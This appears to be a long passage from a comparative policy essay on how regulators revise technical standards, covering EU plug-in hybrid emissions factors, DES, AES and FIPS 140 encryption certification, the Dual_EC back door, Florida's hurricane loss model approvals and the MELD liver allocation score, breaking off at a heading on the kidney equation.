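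The EU lowered the utility factors in 2025 and planned a second reduction for late 2026 and 2027. It adopted this schedule in early 2023, a year before the Commission published the first on-board results, so those results can't have prompted it. Researchers had already found a large gap using company-car records and drivers' reports. The on-board data confirmed the gap with a far larger sample and showed that it was still growing. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, expected the changes to reduce the gap from about 300% to about 200% in 2027, which would still leave emissions at three times the official value.

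Makers responded to the first reduction by extending their cars' electric range, which raises the utility factor again. T&E's *Still smoking* estimates that this offset three-quarters of the increase in official CO2 for the upgraded models. T&E takes this as proof that the correction improves cars. A longer range helps drivers who charge often, but the same report attributes the widening gap for 2024 cars partly to heavier, more powerful models with longer ranges and electric motors that are too weak. Some of the offset may therefore not reflect lower emissions on the road, and only road data on the upgraded cars can show how much.

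On November 28, 2026, one day before the second reduction was due to begin, the Commission proposed postponing it until January 2030 for cars with an electric range of at least 80 km. It said this would encourage longer ranges and give carmakers time to invest, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026). After the delay, it plans to update the factors regularly from road data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object. *Good on Paper* (LeRaffl, 2026) gives December 8 as the date of the committee vote.

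The carmakers have a reasonable case for predictable rules, since they design cars years in advance, but they have known about the second reduction since 2023. They also have a lot to lose from it. Plug-in hybrids made up 9.7% of new cars in 2025, so counting them at 145 g/km instead of 24 would raise the average for all new cars by about 12 g/km. The official average that year was 96.7 g/km, which European Environment Agency figures show was 10 g/km lower than in 2024.

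On-board meters let a regulator notice a problem sooner, though not immediately. Data on cars registered in 2024 came out in the late summer of 2026. New models approved under Euro 7, the next set of rules, must send their data wirelessly, which should shorten the delay. But late discovery was only part of the trouble with the NEDC. The ICCT was publishing its comparisons by 2012, and the EU did not start replacing the test until 2017. With plug-in hybrids, the Commission proposed to wait even though it had official data on millions of cars and a correction already written into law.

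Díaz and colleagues recommend a mechanism that would lower a maker's CO2 target as its gap grows. If a maker had a target of 93.6 g/km and its gap rose from 18% to 20%, a proportional correction would reduce the target to about 92. The maker would then gain nothing from an improvement that appeared only in the laboratory. EU law requires the Commission to assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026, for possible use from 2030, but Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow it to start in 2027.

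## Encryption standards and certified cryptographic software

Drivers' fuel records revealed the weakness of Europe's car test only gradually. Critics of the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) could estimate the cost of breaking it before the government adopted it, yet federal agencies could still use it 30 years later.

Encryption scrambles data with a secret key so that only someone who has the key can read it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approves the algorithms that US agencies may use to protect unclassified data. It also certifies products, each of which is one version of the software or hardware that carries out these published algorithms. An agency that wants to change algorithms therefore also needs a certified product that uses the new one.

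### A weakness that experts could forecast

IBM designed DES, the National Security Agency (NSA) modified it, and the government adopted it in 1977. A DES key has 56 bits, which allows about 72 quadrillion keys. A fast enough machine can try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work.

In his foreword to *Cracking DES*, Whitfield Diffie (1998) recalls estimating in 1975 that a $650 million machine could find a DES key in a week. By 1977, he and Martin Hellman had lowered the estimate to a $20 million machine that would take a day. Experts at a government workshop put the cost at $72 million or more, according to a report by NIST, then the National Bureau of Standards. Some said the cost would fall tenfold every five years, but the general view was that the key was long enough.

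Even if the cost fell only tenfold every ten years, a machine that cost $72 million in 1977 would cost $720,000 by 1997. The government could have used such a forecast to set an expiry date for DES. Instead, it chose to review the standard about every five years.

NIST reaffirmed DES in 1983, 1987 and 1993. Smid, the official who led the search for a successor, reports in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that organisations with a lot of DES equipment usually supported reaffirmation unless someone could point to a major weakness. Banks used DES for card PINs and money transfers. They faced a switching cost and a network effect, since a bank can't change its encryption alone if other banks have to read its messages.

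The 1993 decision is the hardest to defend. That year, Michael Wiener presented a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in 3.5 hours on average. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) recommended triple encryption for many uses. NIST promised only to consider stronger alternatives at the next review, in 1998. NIST later explained in *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) that it had thought the key would last for the standard's expected life, and that users could move to triple DES when they needed more security.

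Triple DES encrypts data with one key, decrypts the result with a second and encrypts it again with a third. This takes about three times as much computing as DES. If all three keys are the same, the first two steps cancel out and the result is ordinary DES, so a triple DES device can exchange messages with an old DES device. This made a gradual change possible. NIST could have approved triple DES in 1993, but it didn't tell agencies they could use it until 1997 and didn't add it to the standard until 1999.

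### The 1998 machine and the slow withdrawal

By early 1998, volunteers had twice found a DES key by sharing the search among thousands of computers, the second time in 39 days. Diffie pointed out that a spy could hardly use this method, because the search would not stay secret. In July, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, answered this objection with a machine it had built in less than a year for under $250,000. EFF reported that the machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours.

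With some luck, the machine found the key after trying only about a quarter of the possible keys. At the same speed, an average search would have taken almost five days, which was still fast enough for a criminal group or a small country to read valuable messages. Cryptographers already knew that such a machine was possible, so it mainly showed how cheap one would be to build. At the time, between a third and half of the encryption products on the market used DES.

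Replacing DES could not protect messages that someone had already copied. Diffie also expected people to keep using DES for decades because they had invested so much in equipment for it.

From March 2000, NIST allowed single DES only in existing systems. It withdrew the standard on May 19, 2005, and gave agencies until May 19, 2007 to stop using it. After that, NIST's *DES Transition Plan* (2005) barred agencies from using products whose only approved algorithm was DES. Federal use of DES ended almost nine years after the machine broke it.

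Triple DES was meant as a stopgap until a successor arrived in about 2001, but NIST allowed it for new encryption through December 31, 2023, and withdrew its specification the next day. In the meantime, NIST kept lowering the limit on how much data users could encrypt with one set of three keys, from about 34 gigabytes in 2012 to 8 megabytes in 2017. These limits reduced the risk but also made triple DES less useful.

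### How an open competition chose AES

Some officials may have hoped that Skipjack, a secret government algorithm, would replace DES. The government proposed it in 1993 as part of a chip that would let investigators with a court order recover the key. Outside experts could not examine the algorithm freely, and manufacturers expected foreign customers to reject the chip. In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in the key recovery system.

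NIST took the opposite approach in January 1997, when it announced a public competition for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Anyone could enter, but the winner had to let everyone use the design royalty-free. NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, so the only reward for entrants was the honour of winning, and for other cryptographers it was the chance to attack new designs.

By August 1998, NIST had 15 complete entries. Their designers defended them at public conferences, where other cryptographers tried to find weaknesses. At a conference in March 1999, 77 people said that Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, should be a finalist, and only one said it should not. Researchers had claimed attacks on five of the 15 designs by the time NIST chose five finalists that August. Despite a rumour in Europe that IBM would win, NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and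 approved it as AES in late 2001.

NIST also considered approving several algorithms, so that users would have another if one failed. Manufacturers objected that customers would expect products to support all of them. NIST chose one algorithm partly because other approved algorithms, such as triple DES, would provide some protection if AES failed (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001, *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*). NIST has since withdrawn triple DES, so it is no longer an approved fallback. But AES allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so users can still choose a longer key without changing the algorithm.

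NIST validated 45 implementations of AES in 2002 and 830 in 2019. NIST's open selection process probably helped adoption, because manufacturers and foreign experts had taken part from the start. But AES was also faster than triple DES, so users had a reason to switch even if they didn't care how NIST had chosen it.

### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

An approved algorithm can still fail because of a programming mistake. NIST and its Canadian partner therefore certify cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and handle keys, under the FIPS 140 standard. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and government reviewers check the laboratory's report. Federal agencies that need encryption must use a certified module. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* says the agency regards data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext".

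808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that a certificate applies to an exact version of a cryptographic module in a specific configuration. The laboratory checks that the module runs approved algorithms correctly, tests itself at startup and can erase its keys. It does not examine the application that uses the module or the people who manage the keys.

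Tying the certificate to one version makes sense because a small change in the code can ruin the encryption, but it also discourages repairs. Even if a developer fixes a serious flaw within a day, an agency has to choose between the certified version, which still has the flaw, and the repaired version, which has no certificate yet and which NIST officially treats as no encryption at all.

NIST accepts some updates to certified modules without changing the certificate's expiry date, but it still has to process them. US medical device regulators, by contrast, can approve some future changes in advance.

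In July 2026 FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US agencies, advised cloud companies on a similar choice between an old module whose certificate was about to lapse and a newer one still awaiting approval. They could use either but had to record the choice as an open vulnerability. This is more sensible than treating every uncertified module as worthless, because it lets companies compare the risks, though FedRAMP said it would not help them decide.

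A certificate can be valuable even to customers who don't use the certified configuration. A sales engineer told 808bits that over 90% of one manufacturer's customers for certified hardware ran it with the certified mode off. This is one person's estimate, but it suggests that some customers buy the certificate to satisfy a purchasing rule, much as bond issuers bought ratings for regulatory relief. 808bits also mentions a certified YubiKey, a small device for secure logins, that was weaker than the ordinary model because of a flaw in the self-tests required for certification.

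### How long certification takes

OpenSSL is a free encryption library built into many other products. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that in April 2025 OpenSSL's developers released new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, but did not receive a certificate for the module containing them until November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that use OpenSSL then had to add the certified module to their own products and test it.

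Long waits go back to at least September 2020, when NIST warned of a significant backlog. In July 2026, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. By November 30, the review queue had fallen to 181, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026).

Government reviewers caused only some of the delay. Of the 172 modules named on the list, 52 were waiting for a laboratory to resolve reviewers' comments, and another 13 were waiting to be resubmitted. Hiring more reviewers would therefore shorten only part of the wait. One computer drive had been waiting for its review to start since August 2025, but a review can't start until the laboratory has paid a fee.

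NIST has tried to speed up validation. In 2023 it drafted a guide to automating more of the programme's testing and reporting. It has also used interim validation, which gives a module a shorter-lived certificate after a lighter review. OpenSSL offers another shortcut by letting companies put their own name on its certificate if they leave the module unchanged. The queue has become shorter, but it isn't clear from the published figures which measures helped.

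### The September 2026 cut-off

NIST also had to replace FIPS 140-2, the 2001 standard it used to certify modules. The successor, FIPS 140-3, adopted an international standard because companies now sell encryption products worldwide.

| Date | Step in the change to FIPS 140-3 |
|---|---|
| August 2015 | NIST asks for comments on adopting the international standard, published in 2012 |
| September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 takes effect |
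| September 2020 | NIST begins accepting modules for certification under FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2021 | NIST stops accepting most new modules under FIPS 140-2 |
| September 21, 2026 | NIST moves the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list |

The change took 11 years from the first request for comments, and by then the international text was 14 years old. But NIST kept to the final date, which it had announced at least six years earlier, even though hundreds of replacement modules were still awaiting certification that summer. US mortgage regulators and the European Commission, by contrast, postponed comparable deadlines.

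This deadline was easier to keep because its consequences were mild. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* explains that modules on the historical list keep running, but agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. Agencies did not have to switch off working systems on September 21, but a supplier without a new certificate could have trouble selling to the government even if nobody had found anything wrong with its product.

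The cut-off therefore pushed suppliers to update what they sold but did less to remove old modules from existing systems. The 2007 DES deadline was stricter because it ended federal use as well as new purchases. That made sense for DES, which anyone with $250,000 could break, but a module certified under an older standard is not necessarily unsafe.

### Dual_EC and the limits of testing

Certification also failed to keep Dual_EC, a suspect random number generator, out of approved products. Encryption software uses such generators to create keys, so someone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006, NIST approved Dual_EC, which the NSA had promoted, along with three other generators.

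Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. At each step, it multiplies its secret internal number, *s*, by Q to produce its output and by P to produce its next internal number. Suppose someone chose the points so that P = *d*Q and kept *d* secret. That person could take the output point *s*Q and multiply it by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The result reveals the next internal number, and therefore all later output. The generator hides 16 bits of each output, but an attacker can try all 65,536 possibilities.

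In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly demonstrated this possible back door. They could not tell whether anyone knew *d*. NIST kept Dual_EC on its approved list and did not advise against using it until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST removed the generator from the standard in 2015.

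Certified products included Dual_EC throughout this period, and the security company RSA made it the default in a widely used library. Laboratories checked whether a product followed the approved method, so a product that implemented Dual_EC correctly could pass even if the method had a back door.

The tests did not always catch broken code either. In late 2013, OpenSSL's developers disclosed that a bug had kept Dual_EC from ever working in their certified module. They did not fix it because even a tiny correction would have required more validation work for a generator that nobody should use.

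The difficulty of switching can't explain why Dual_EC stayed approved, because the same standard contained three alternatives. NIST could have withdrawn it in 2007 with little disruption to most users. NIST had no proof of a back door, but with good substitutes available, a credible suspicion should have been enough reason to withdraw it.

### Preparing for quantum computers

A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet connections and digital signatures. An attacker can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. NIST therefore started another open competition in 2016, this time planning to approve several algorithms. It received 69 acceptable entries and published the first standards in August 2024.

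NIST also announced dates for retiring the old methods in October 2026, in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve methods at all approved key sizes after 2030, which means that users may continue to use them but must accept the risk. A 2024 draft had applied this date only to the weakest keys and proposed banning all the old methods after 2035.

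Early dates give manufacturers time to prepare and customers a reason to ask for new products, but they don't produce certified modules. In December 2026, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main new algorithms, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, and only 14 covered ML-DSA. Web browsers already used post-quantum methods to agree on keys, so someone browsing the web could have better protection against quantum computers than an agency waiting for certified software.

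Designing products so that algorithms can be swapped helps with this problem. An application can send every encryption request to a separate library through a fixed interface, so engineers can replace the library without rewriting the application. Many products don't work this way. Hurst notes that some manufacturers build OpenSSL directly into their programs, sometimes in several copies, so updating the copy on the customer's computer doesn't affect those programs, and the customer has to wait for the manufacturer to update them.

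Even a well-designed product can't always switch algorithms on its own. If it starts signing messages with ML-DSA, the recipients need software that can check the new signatures. The replacement module also needs a certificate, and its tested configuration covers only the operating systems on which the laboratory tested it.

Engineers can combine an old method of agreeing on keys with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. This hybrid approach protects users if quantum computers arrive early or if someone finds a flaw in the new algorithm. Ivezic reports that NIST's final plan confirms a way to certify the hybrid approach, so agencies can start using the new method before they fully trust it.

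Announced dates work best against threats that experts can foresee, as they could with DES. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to cryptographic weaknesses found with their AI models. If someone suddenly broke an approved algorithm, agencies could need a replacement within days. At the pace of OpenSSL's last certificate, a module with new algorithms would take more than a year and a half to certify, so NIST would need to let agencies use the module before finishing its review.

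## Florida's approval of hurricane loss models

Florida revises its standards for hurricane loss models every two years, and its approval of a model lapses unless the model passes a later set. By contrast, NIST did not retire the last certificates under its 2001 standard for encryption modules until September 2026. Florida's system dates from 1995, when the state created an expert panel to settle disputes among actuaries and bring about what *Fla. Stat. 627.0628* calls "continuing improvement" in their methods.

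### How a model turns storms into premiums

A county can go decades without a hurricane and then lose thousands of homes in one night, so an insurer can't set rates by averaging the last few years' claims. A hurricane loss model simulates a great many possible storms. One part draws each storm's path, size and strength at random, based on the historical record, and calculates the wind at each address. Another estimates how much damage that wind would do to a given type of building. The last part converts the damage into an insurance payment by applying the policy's deductible and limits.

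Suppose a house has a $6,000 deductible. The model predicts a storm that does $30,000 of damage once in 50 years and one that does $120,000 of damage once in 200 years. The insurer's expected payment is $24,000 ÷ 50 plus $114,000 ÷ 200, or $1,050 a year. Actuaries call this the loss cost, and the premium has to cover it along with the insurer's expenses and profit. If a new version predicts the severe storm once in 100 years, the loss cost rises to $1,620 and the owner faces a much higher premium for the same house.

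The model also estimates the probable maximum loss, which is a total that an insurer's losses have a small chance, such as 1%, of exceeding in a year. Insurers use this figure to decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers) to buy.

### Who reviews the models

The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology sets out the rules in its *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025). An insurer that uses hurricane losses to justify its rates must use a method the commission has accepted and may not adjust that method. The law does not specify which accepted model the insurer must use.

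The state's chief financial officer appoints five of the commission's twelve members: an insurance company actuary and university experts in statistics, meteorology, computer systems and insurance finance. The other members include a structural engineer, the state's insurance consumer advocate and the head of Citizens, the state-backed insurer. In November 2025, all five seats filled by the chief financial officer were vacant, so the commission had no meteorologist or statistician. The officer's appointees serve only until the officer's term ends, and Florida had changed its chief financial officer since the previous report, which probably explains the vacancies.

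A separate professional team does most of the technical checking. Its eleven specialists visit each firm, inspect its code and data, and watch the model run. Seeing the model run live makes it harder for a firm to recalibrate it just to produce good results. The team's visit to Applied Research Associates (ARA), an engineering firm, lasted three days, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2023).

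The team may only verify that a model meets the standards. It doesn't judge whether the model is appropriate, and it may not tell a firm how to fix a fault. The commission has to vote in public, but firms show their trade secrets to the team and the commission in closed meetings, so outsiders can't examine a model as thoroughly as cryptographers could examine the candidates for AES.

### One cycle, from new standards to expiry

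The current cycle began in autumn 2025 and runs for more than four years.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | The commission adopts the 2025 standards |
| November 1, 2026 | Deadline for firms to submit models |
| January 2027 | The commission reviews the submissions and lists what firms must correct |
| January to April 2027 | The professional team audits the models on site |
| April to May 2027 | The team makes further visits if necessary |
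| May to July 2027 | The commission votes on each model |
| November 1, 2029 | Acceptance expires |
| March 1, 2030 | Insurers' last day to use an expired model in a rate filing |

A model has to pass all 38 standards, so a majority vote against it on a single one is enough to reject it. The firm then has 30 days to appeal. If it loses, it has to wait for the next set of standards, which the commission will adopt in 2027.

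By November 2025, six models had passed the previous set, the 2023 standards. They came from Verisk, Moody's, Cotality, Karen Clark & Company (KCC), Impact Forecasting and Florida International University, which runs a public model. Acceptances under the 2019 standards expired in November 2023, and those under the 2021 standards were due to expire in November 2025. If that pattern holds, the six models' acceptances will expire in November 2027. Models accepted in mid-2027 would then be valid alongside them for several months, a short version of the parallel acceptance that brought a second credit score into the mortgage market.

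### Why an old model can't simply stay

Under Florida's rules, a model loses its approval unless the firm shows that it still deserves it. The commission therefore doesn't have to make a case against a model that insurers already use. NIST, by contrast, could keep DES in force just by reaffirming it.

Accepting several models also limits what any one modeling firm can charge, because an insurer can switch from an expensive model to another that is already accepted. But Florida had an easier task than the mortgage regulator. Investors wanted the same credit score on every loan, so lenders were reluctant to switch alone. An insurer can file rates based on one model even if all its competitors use another, so little is lost when insurers use different models.

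An insurer that wants higher rates can also shop for the accepted model that predicts the largest losses for the houses it covers. A 2023 state law lets insurers average the results of two or more models, according to Insurance Journal, a trade publication. Averaging makes rates less dependent on one model's peculiarities, but it is optional, so an insurer can still pick the model that suits it best. Disclosure is a better safeguard, because every modeling firm has to publish its model's estimates for the same set of insured properties, which lets the state's rate reviewers see whether an insurer has chosen an outlier.

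The commission also updates the test. Of the 38 standards adopted in 2025, three are new and 31 contain substantive changes. One new standard requires firms to document how they use AI in their models and how they measure whether it works. Frequent revision makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the test, the way carmakers tuned their cars to the NEDC.

Between reviews, the commission's response to an error depends on how much the correction changes the model's loss estimates. If no estimate changes, the firm only has to document the correction and the model stays approved. If an estimate changes by up to 1% in any postal area, the firm has 14 days to revise the model. If the change is larger, the commission suspends the model immediately, and the firm loses its acceptance if it can't correct the error within 60 days.

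Impact Forecasting reported a harmless error on April 4, 2023, and the Florida commission (2023) replied on June 19. Updates to the software that runs a model can take effect sooner, because insurers may use them for up to 60 days while waiting for the commission's letter. None of these corrections extends the expiry date. Makers of encryption software would benefit from a similar scheme for small repairs. A weakness of Florida's scheme is that it relies heavily on firms to report their own errors, even though a firm that finds a large one knows that reporting it will suspend its product.

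### Whether acceptance means accuracy

Under the law, the commission judges whether models are "accurate or reliable", but the law doesn't define either word. The commission defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards. It explains that accuracy can't mean an exact match with known facts, because these models simulate storms that haven't happened. It considers a model reliable if repeated runs give statistically similar results without any known bias.

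Critics have long argued that this kind of review checks a model's methods more than the accuracy of its results. In 1999, Pielke, Dowton and colleagues noted in *Evaluation of Catastrophe Models Using a Normalized Historical Record* that evaluators typically inspected a model's data, varied its assumptions, compared it with other models and read the modellers' résumés. Florida used similar criteria. The paper proposed testing models instead against past losses, adjusted to what the same storms would cost today.

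In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017), Jessica Weinkle and Roger Pielke Jr. took the criticism further, using Florida's rate-setting to question the common assumptions that science can measure hurricane risk accurately and that its measurements should determine insurance prices. Weinkle had earlier argued in *The Prediction Racket* (2013) that Florida's officials turn to models to reduce uncertainty and end up describing "ever more risk."

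Changes between model versions partly support this criticism. According to Pielke (2012), Weinkle found that the estimated chance of a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest type, hitting Florida had roughly doubled in several models. In the example above, doubling the chance of the severe storm raised the loss cost by 54%. But very few Category 5 storms have struck the state, so one more, or a new estimate of an old storm's strength, can greatly change the apparent frequency. A large revision can therefore be a reasonable response to new evidence, and it also shows how uncertain the earlier estimate was.

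A dispute over short-term forecasts shows the same difficulty. In 2006, the modelling firm RMS, now part of Moody's, argued that the long-run record had become a poor guide to the next few years. The same 2012 blog post, which is satirical, says that a 2006 change to the RMS model cost Florida homeowners $82 billion. That figure is best read as a critic's claim. KCC later found that the losses predicted by the industry's short-term forecasts were far above actual losses, as Pielke (2010) reported, and concluded that such forecasts weren't credible enough for pricing insurance.

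A few quiet years are weak evidence, however. If the chance of a disastrous year is one in ten, there is a 59% chance that five years in a row will pass without one. KCC also now sells a competing model. Its advice not to base prices on short-term forecasts is still sensible, because the same lack of data makes it hard to show that the forecasts are right.

The commission's best answer to its critics is that its standards require firms to show that their models can reproduce the losses from known hurricanes. A marked-up copy of the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) shows that the commission has added a comparison with claims paid by Citizens. But firms may keep the results secret, so the comparison will do little to persuade people outside the commission.

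Modellers also point out that new versions use new evidence. Version 23 of Moody's model, which the commission accepted under its 2021 standards, added about $80 billion in industry losses from storms including Ida in 2021 and Ian in 2022, according to Reinsurance News' *Moody's RMS receives FCHLPM approval for version 23*.

The commission's review is a reasonable way to catch bad data, coding errors and implausible assumptions, but acceptance doesn't justify treating a model's result as the true risk. The commission reviews each model independently and doesn't require the accepted models to agree. A model is suspended if a correction changes one estimate by 2%, yet two accepted models can differ by much more than that on the same house and both count as accurate. A regulator would learn more about a rate's uncertainty from the spread between the models' estimates than from their acceptance.

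### California's wildfire models

California began a similar review in 2025, when it started letting insurers use wildfire models to set rates. Verisk applied on January 2, the first possible day, and Moody's applied the next day, according to National Mortgage News' *California allows wildfire cat models, waits for insurance industry reaction*. Insurance Journal's *California Department of Insurance Completes Final Review of Wildfire Model* (2025) reported on July 24 that Verisk's model was the first to complete the review. KCC's model had done so by August 1 and Moody's by August 4.

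The three reviews ended within about two weeks of one another, so no firm had time to become the default choice before its rivals arrived.

California's review took about seven months, roughly as long as Florida allows between submission and vote. Musselwhite (2025) reports that a state adviser examined every component of KCC's model over several months and interviewed the firm's staff. The California Department of Insurance's *Insurance Model Advisor and Pre-Application Required Information Determination Procedure* lists the result for each model by version, so a new version raises the same question there as in Florida. All three firms already had accepted hurricane models in Florida, which suggests that experience with one state's review helps a firm pass another's.

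### Who has left and who has entered

The commission's own list shows how often models have come and gone.

| Year of standards | Accepted models | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1 | Verisk's predecessor enters |
| 1997 | 3 | The predecessors of Moody's and Cotality enter |
| 1998 | 5 | E.W. Blanch and Tillinghast enter |
| 1999 to 2000 | 5 | ARA enters, Tillinghast drops out |
| 2001 to 2005 | 4 | E.W. Blanch drops out |
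| 2006 to 2015 | 5 | Florida International University's public model enters |
| 2017 | 6 | KCC enters |
| 2019 to 2021 | 7 | Impact Forecasting enters |
| 2023 | 6 | ARA drops out |

Accepted models passed the next set of standards in 91 of 94 cases. The list gives no reasons for the three exceptions, so it doesn't show that the commission has ever rejected an existing model. A model may also drop out because its firm merges, loses interest or decides another review isn't worth the cost.

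ARA's departure is the most surprising, since the commission had accepted its model under 17 consecutive sets of standards. Applied Research Associates' *ARA Announces Approval of Hurricane Model by Florida Using Climate Conditioning* (July 2023) presented the latest version as the company's first to reflect the current climate. The commission's acceptance of that version was due to end little more than two years later.

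Renewal can have an effect even though the pass rate is high. Firms can correct faults after the January meeting, during the audit and before a second visit, so a weak model is more likely to improve than to fail. How much each firm had to change before the vote would be a better measure of that effect than the pass rate.

Renewal also costs money every two years, even if the science has not changed much. Each submission needs evidence on every standard and signed statements from experts in five fields, including an engineer with a Florida licence. A large firm can spread this cost over many insurers, but a small one may have only a few customers. One of the commission's principles is that its review must not restrict competition. Three newcomers have entered since 2001, but none was an ordinary start-up. One is a university's public model, another belongs to the insurance broker Aon, and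 the third is KCC, whose founder, Karen Clark, had earlier founded the firm that became Verisk's modelling business.

The rules are also harder on newcomers than on existing firms. The professional team concentrates on the changes in a model it already knows, but must examine a new one in full. A newcomer that misses the deadline or fails the vote may have to wait two years to try again. The commission could shorten that wait by reviewing new models in the years between revisions, when the standards stay the same.

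## Organ allocation scores and the kidney function equation

All US transplant hospitals work under one set of rules for ranking patients for donated organs, whereas Florida insurers can choose among several accepted hurricane models. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs under a federal contract, sets those rules. Its formulas have no expiry date. The OPTN has changed one formula within a year of getting a usable replacement and left another unchanged for two decades.

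### How MELD ranks liver patients

The network offers livers to the sickest patients first. Since 2002, it has ranked adults by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that predicts the risk of dying within 90 days on the waiting list. The original formula uses blood tests for bilirubin, which builds up when the liver fails; creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail; and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots.

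MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Values below 1 count as 1, and creatinine counts only up to 4 mg/dL. In 2016, the network added sodium, because a low level signals a higher risk of death. For scores above 11, the formula became:

MELD-Na = MELD + 1.32 × (137 − sodium) − 0.033 × MELD × (137 − sodium)

MELD 3.0, in use since July 2023, adds albumin, a protein made by the liver, and gives women 1.33 extra points. It also lowers the cap on creatinine to 3 mg/dL.

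MELD 3.0 = 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 × ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 × (137 − sodium) − 0.24 × (137 − sodium) × ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 × ln(INR) + 11.14 × ln(creatinine) + 1.85 × (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 × (3.5 − albumin) × ln(creatinine) + 6

Suppose a woman has a bilirubin of 4.0, an INR of 1.8, a creatinine of 1.2, a sodium of 132 and an albumin of 2.8. The 2002 formula gives her 5.24 + 6.58 + 1.74 + 6.43, or 20 points. The sodium correction adds 6.6 and subtracts 3.3, which brings her to 23. MELD 3.0 gives her 24.5, which rounds to 25.

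Suppose a man has equally damaged kidneys and the same results on the other tests. Men have more muscle on average, and muscle produces creatinine, so his reading might be 1.5.

| Formula | Woman, creatinine 1.2 | Man, creatinine 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MELD (2002) | 20 | 22 |
| MELD-Na (2016) | 23 | 25 |
| MELD 3.0 (2023) | 25 | 25 |

For 21 years, the man would have ranked ahead of the woman because he had more muscle. MELD 3.0 closes most of the gap between their scores, but his is still 0.9 points higher before rounding.

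### Sixteen years to correct the bias against women

*Improving Liver Allocation* (Cafarella, 2022), a briefing for the network's board, reports that women scored 1 to 2.4 points lower than men with similar kidney function. Women were also less likely to get a liver within three years and more likely to die waiting or become too sick for surgery. The earliest paper the briefing cites on the scoring bias, by Cholongitas and colleagues, appeared in March 2007, and another group examined a correction that December. The network began using a correction in July 2023, more than 16 years after the Cholongitas paper.

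The 2016 revision of the formula was an obvious opportunity to change how it treated creatinine. The network did not change it, and Cafarella thinks the women's disadvantage probably grew as a result.

Most of the delay came before the network had a proposal to consider. Its working group was comparing possible revisions by March 2021, Kim and colleagues published MELD 3.0 later that year, and the proposal went to the board on June 27, 2022. Hospitals began using the new score 13 months later. The change took the network a little over two years, after researchers had been publishing evidence of the problem for 14 years.

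One reason for the wait may be that the formula was only part of the problem, since women also have more trouble finding a donor liver of the right size. *Validation of MELD3.0 in 2 centers from different continents* cites a transplant rate for women that was 9% below men's before MELD and 14% below afterwards, which suggests that MELD widened an existing gap. *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities* instead states that MELD created the gap.

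It was also unclear how to correct the error. Low muscle mass causes it, but hospitals have no simple, objective way to measure muscle mass. The liver committee considered using height, which predicted deaths less consistently than sex did. It also considered replacing creatinine with an estimate of kidney function, but this was harder because the most common equations for that estimate included the patient's race, and the network was about to ban them.

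### Testing the new score on past patients

Before the vote, analysts tested MELD 3.0 in a simulator that replays the arrival of patients and donated livers from past years. Analysts can run the same arrivals under two formulas and compare the transplants and deaths. Outsiders can use the simulator too, and *Proposing a Sex-Adjusted Sodium-Adjusted MELD Score for Liver Transplant Allocation* used it to test a rival score.

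The prediction that MELD 3.0 would make access to transplants fairer was better supported than the prediction that it would save lives. Kim and colleagues, who designed the score, used data from 2013 to 2016 and predicted significantly fewer deaths on the waiting list. The national transplant registry used only 2016 data and predicted equal transplant rates for women and men, but no clear change in deaths. *Meld 3.0 for Liver Allocation* (Kwong, Weaver and colleagues, 2022) also found equal transplant rates and no difference in survival.

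Early results fit the more cautious forecast. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* reports that average survival over 180 days on the waiting list fell for both sexes after the switch. The fall could have other causes, since comparing two periods can't isolate the effect of the formula. But the comparison gives no sign that the new score has saved women's lives so far.

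The new formula may also have a weakness. In the public comments collected in OPTN's *Improving Liver Allocation* (2022), Sarah Bernards, Sridhar Tayur and Neil Mehta pointed out that doctors routinely infuse albumin, especially into the sickest patients. An infusion raises the albumin reading, which lowers the score. The committee kept albumin because it improved predictions. However, *Validation of MELD 3.0 and ReMELD-Na scoring systems* found that, in a German group of patients, a version without albumin predicted survival best for men and a different score predicted it best for women.

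### The race term in the kidney equation

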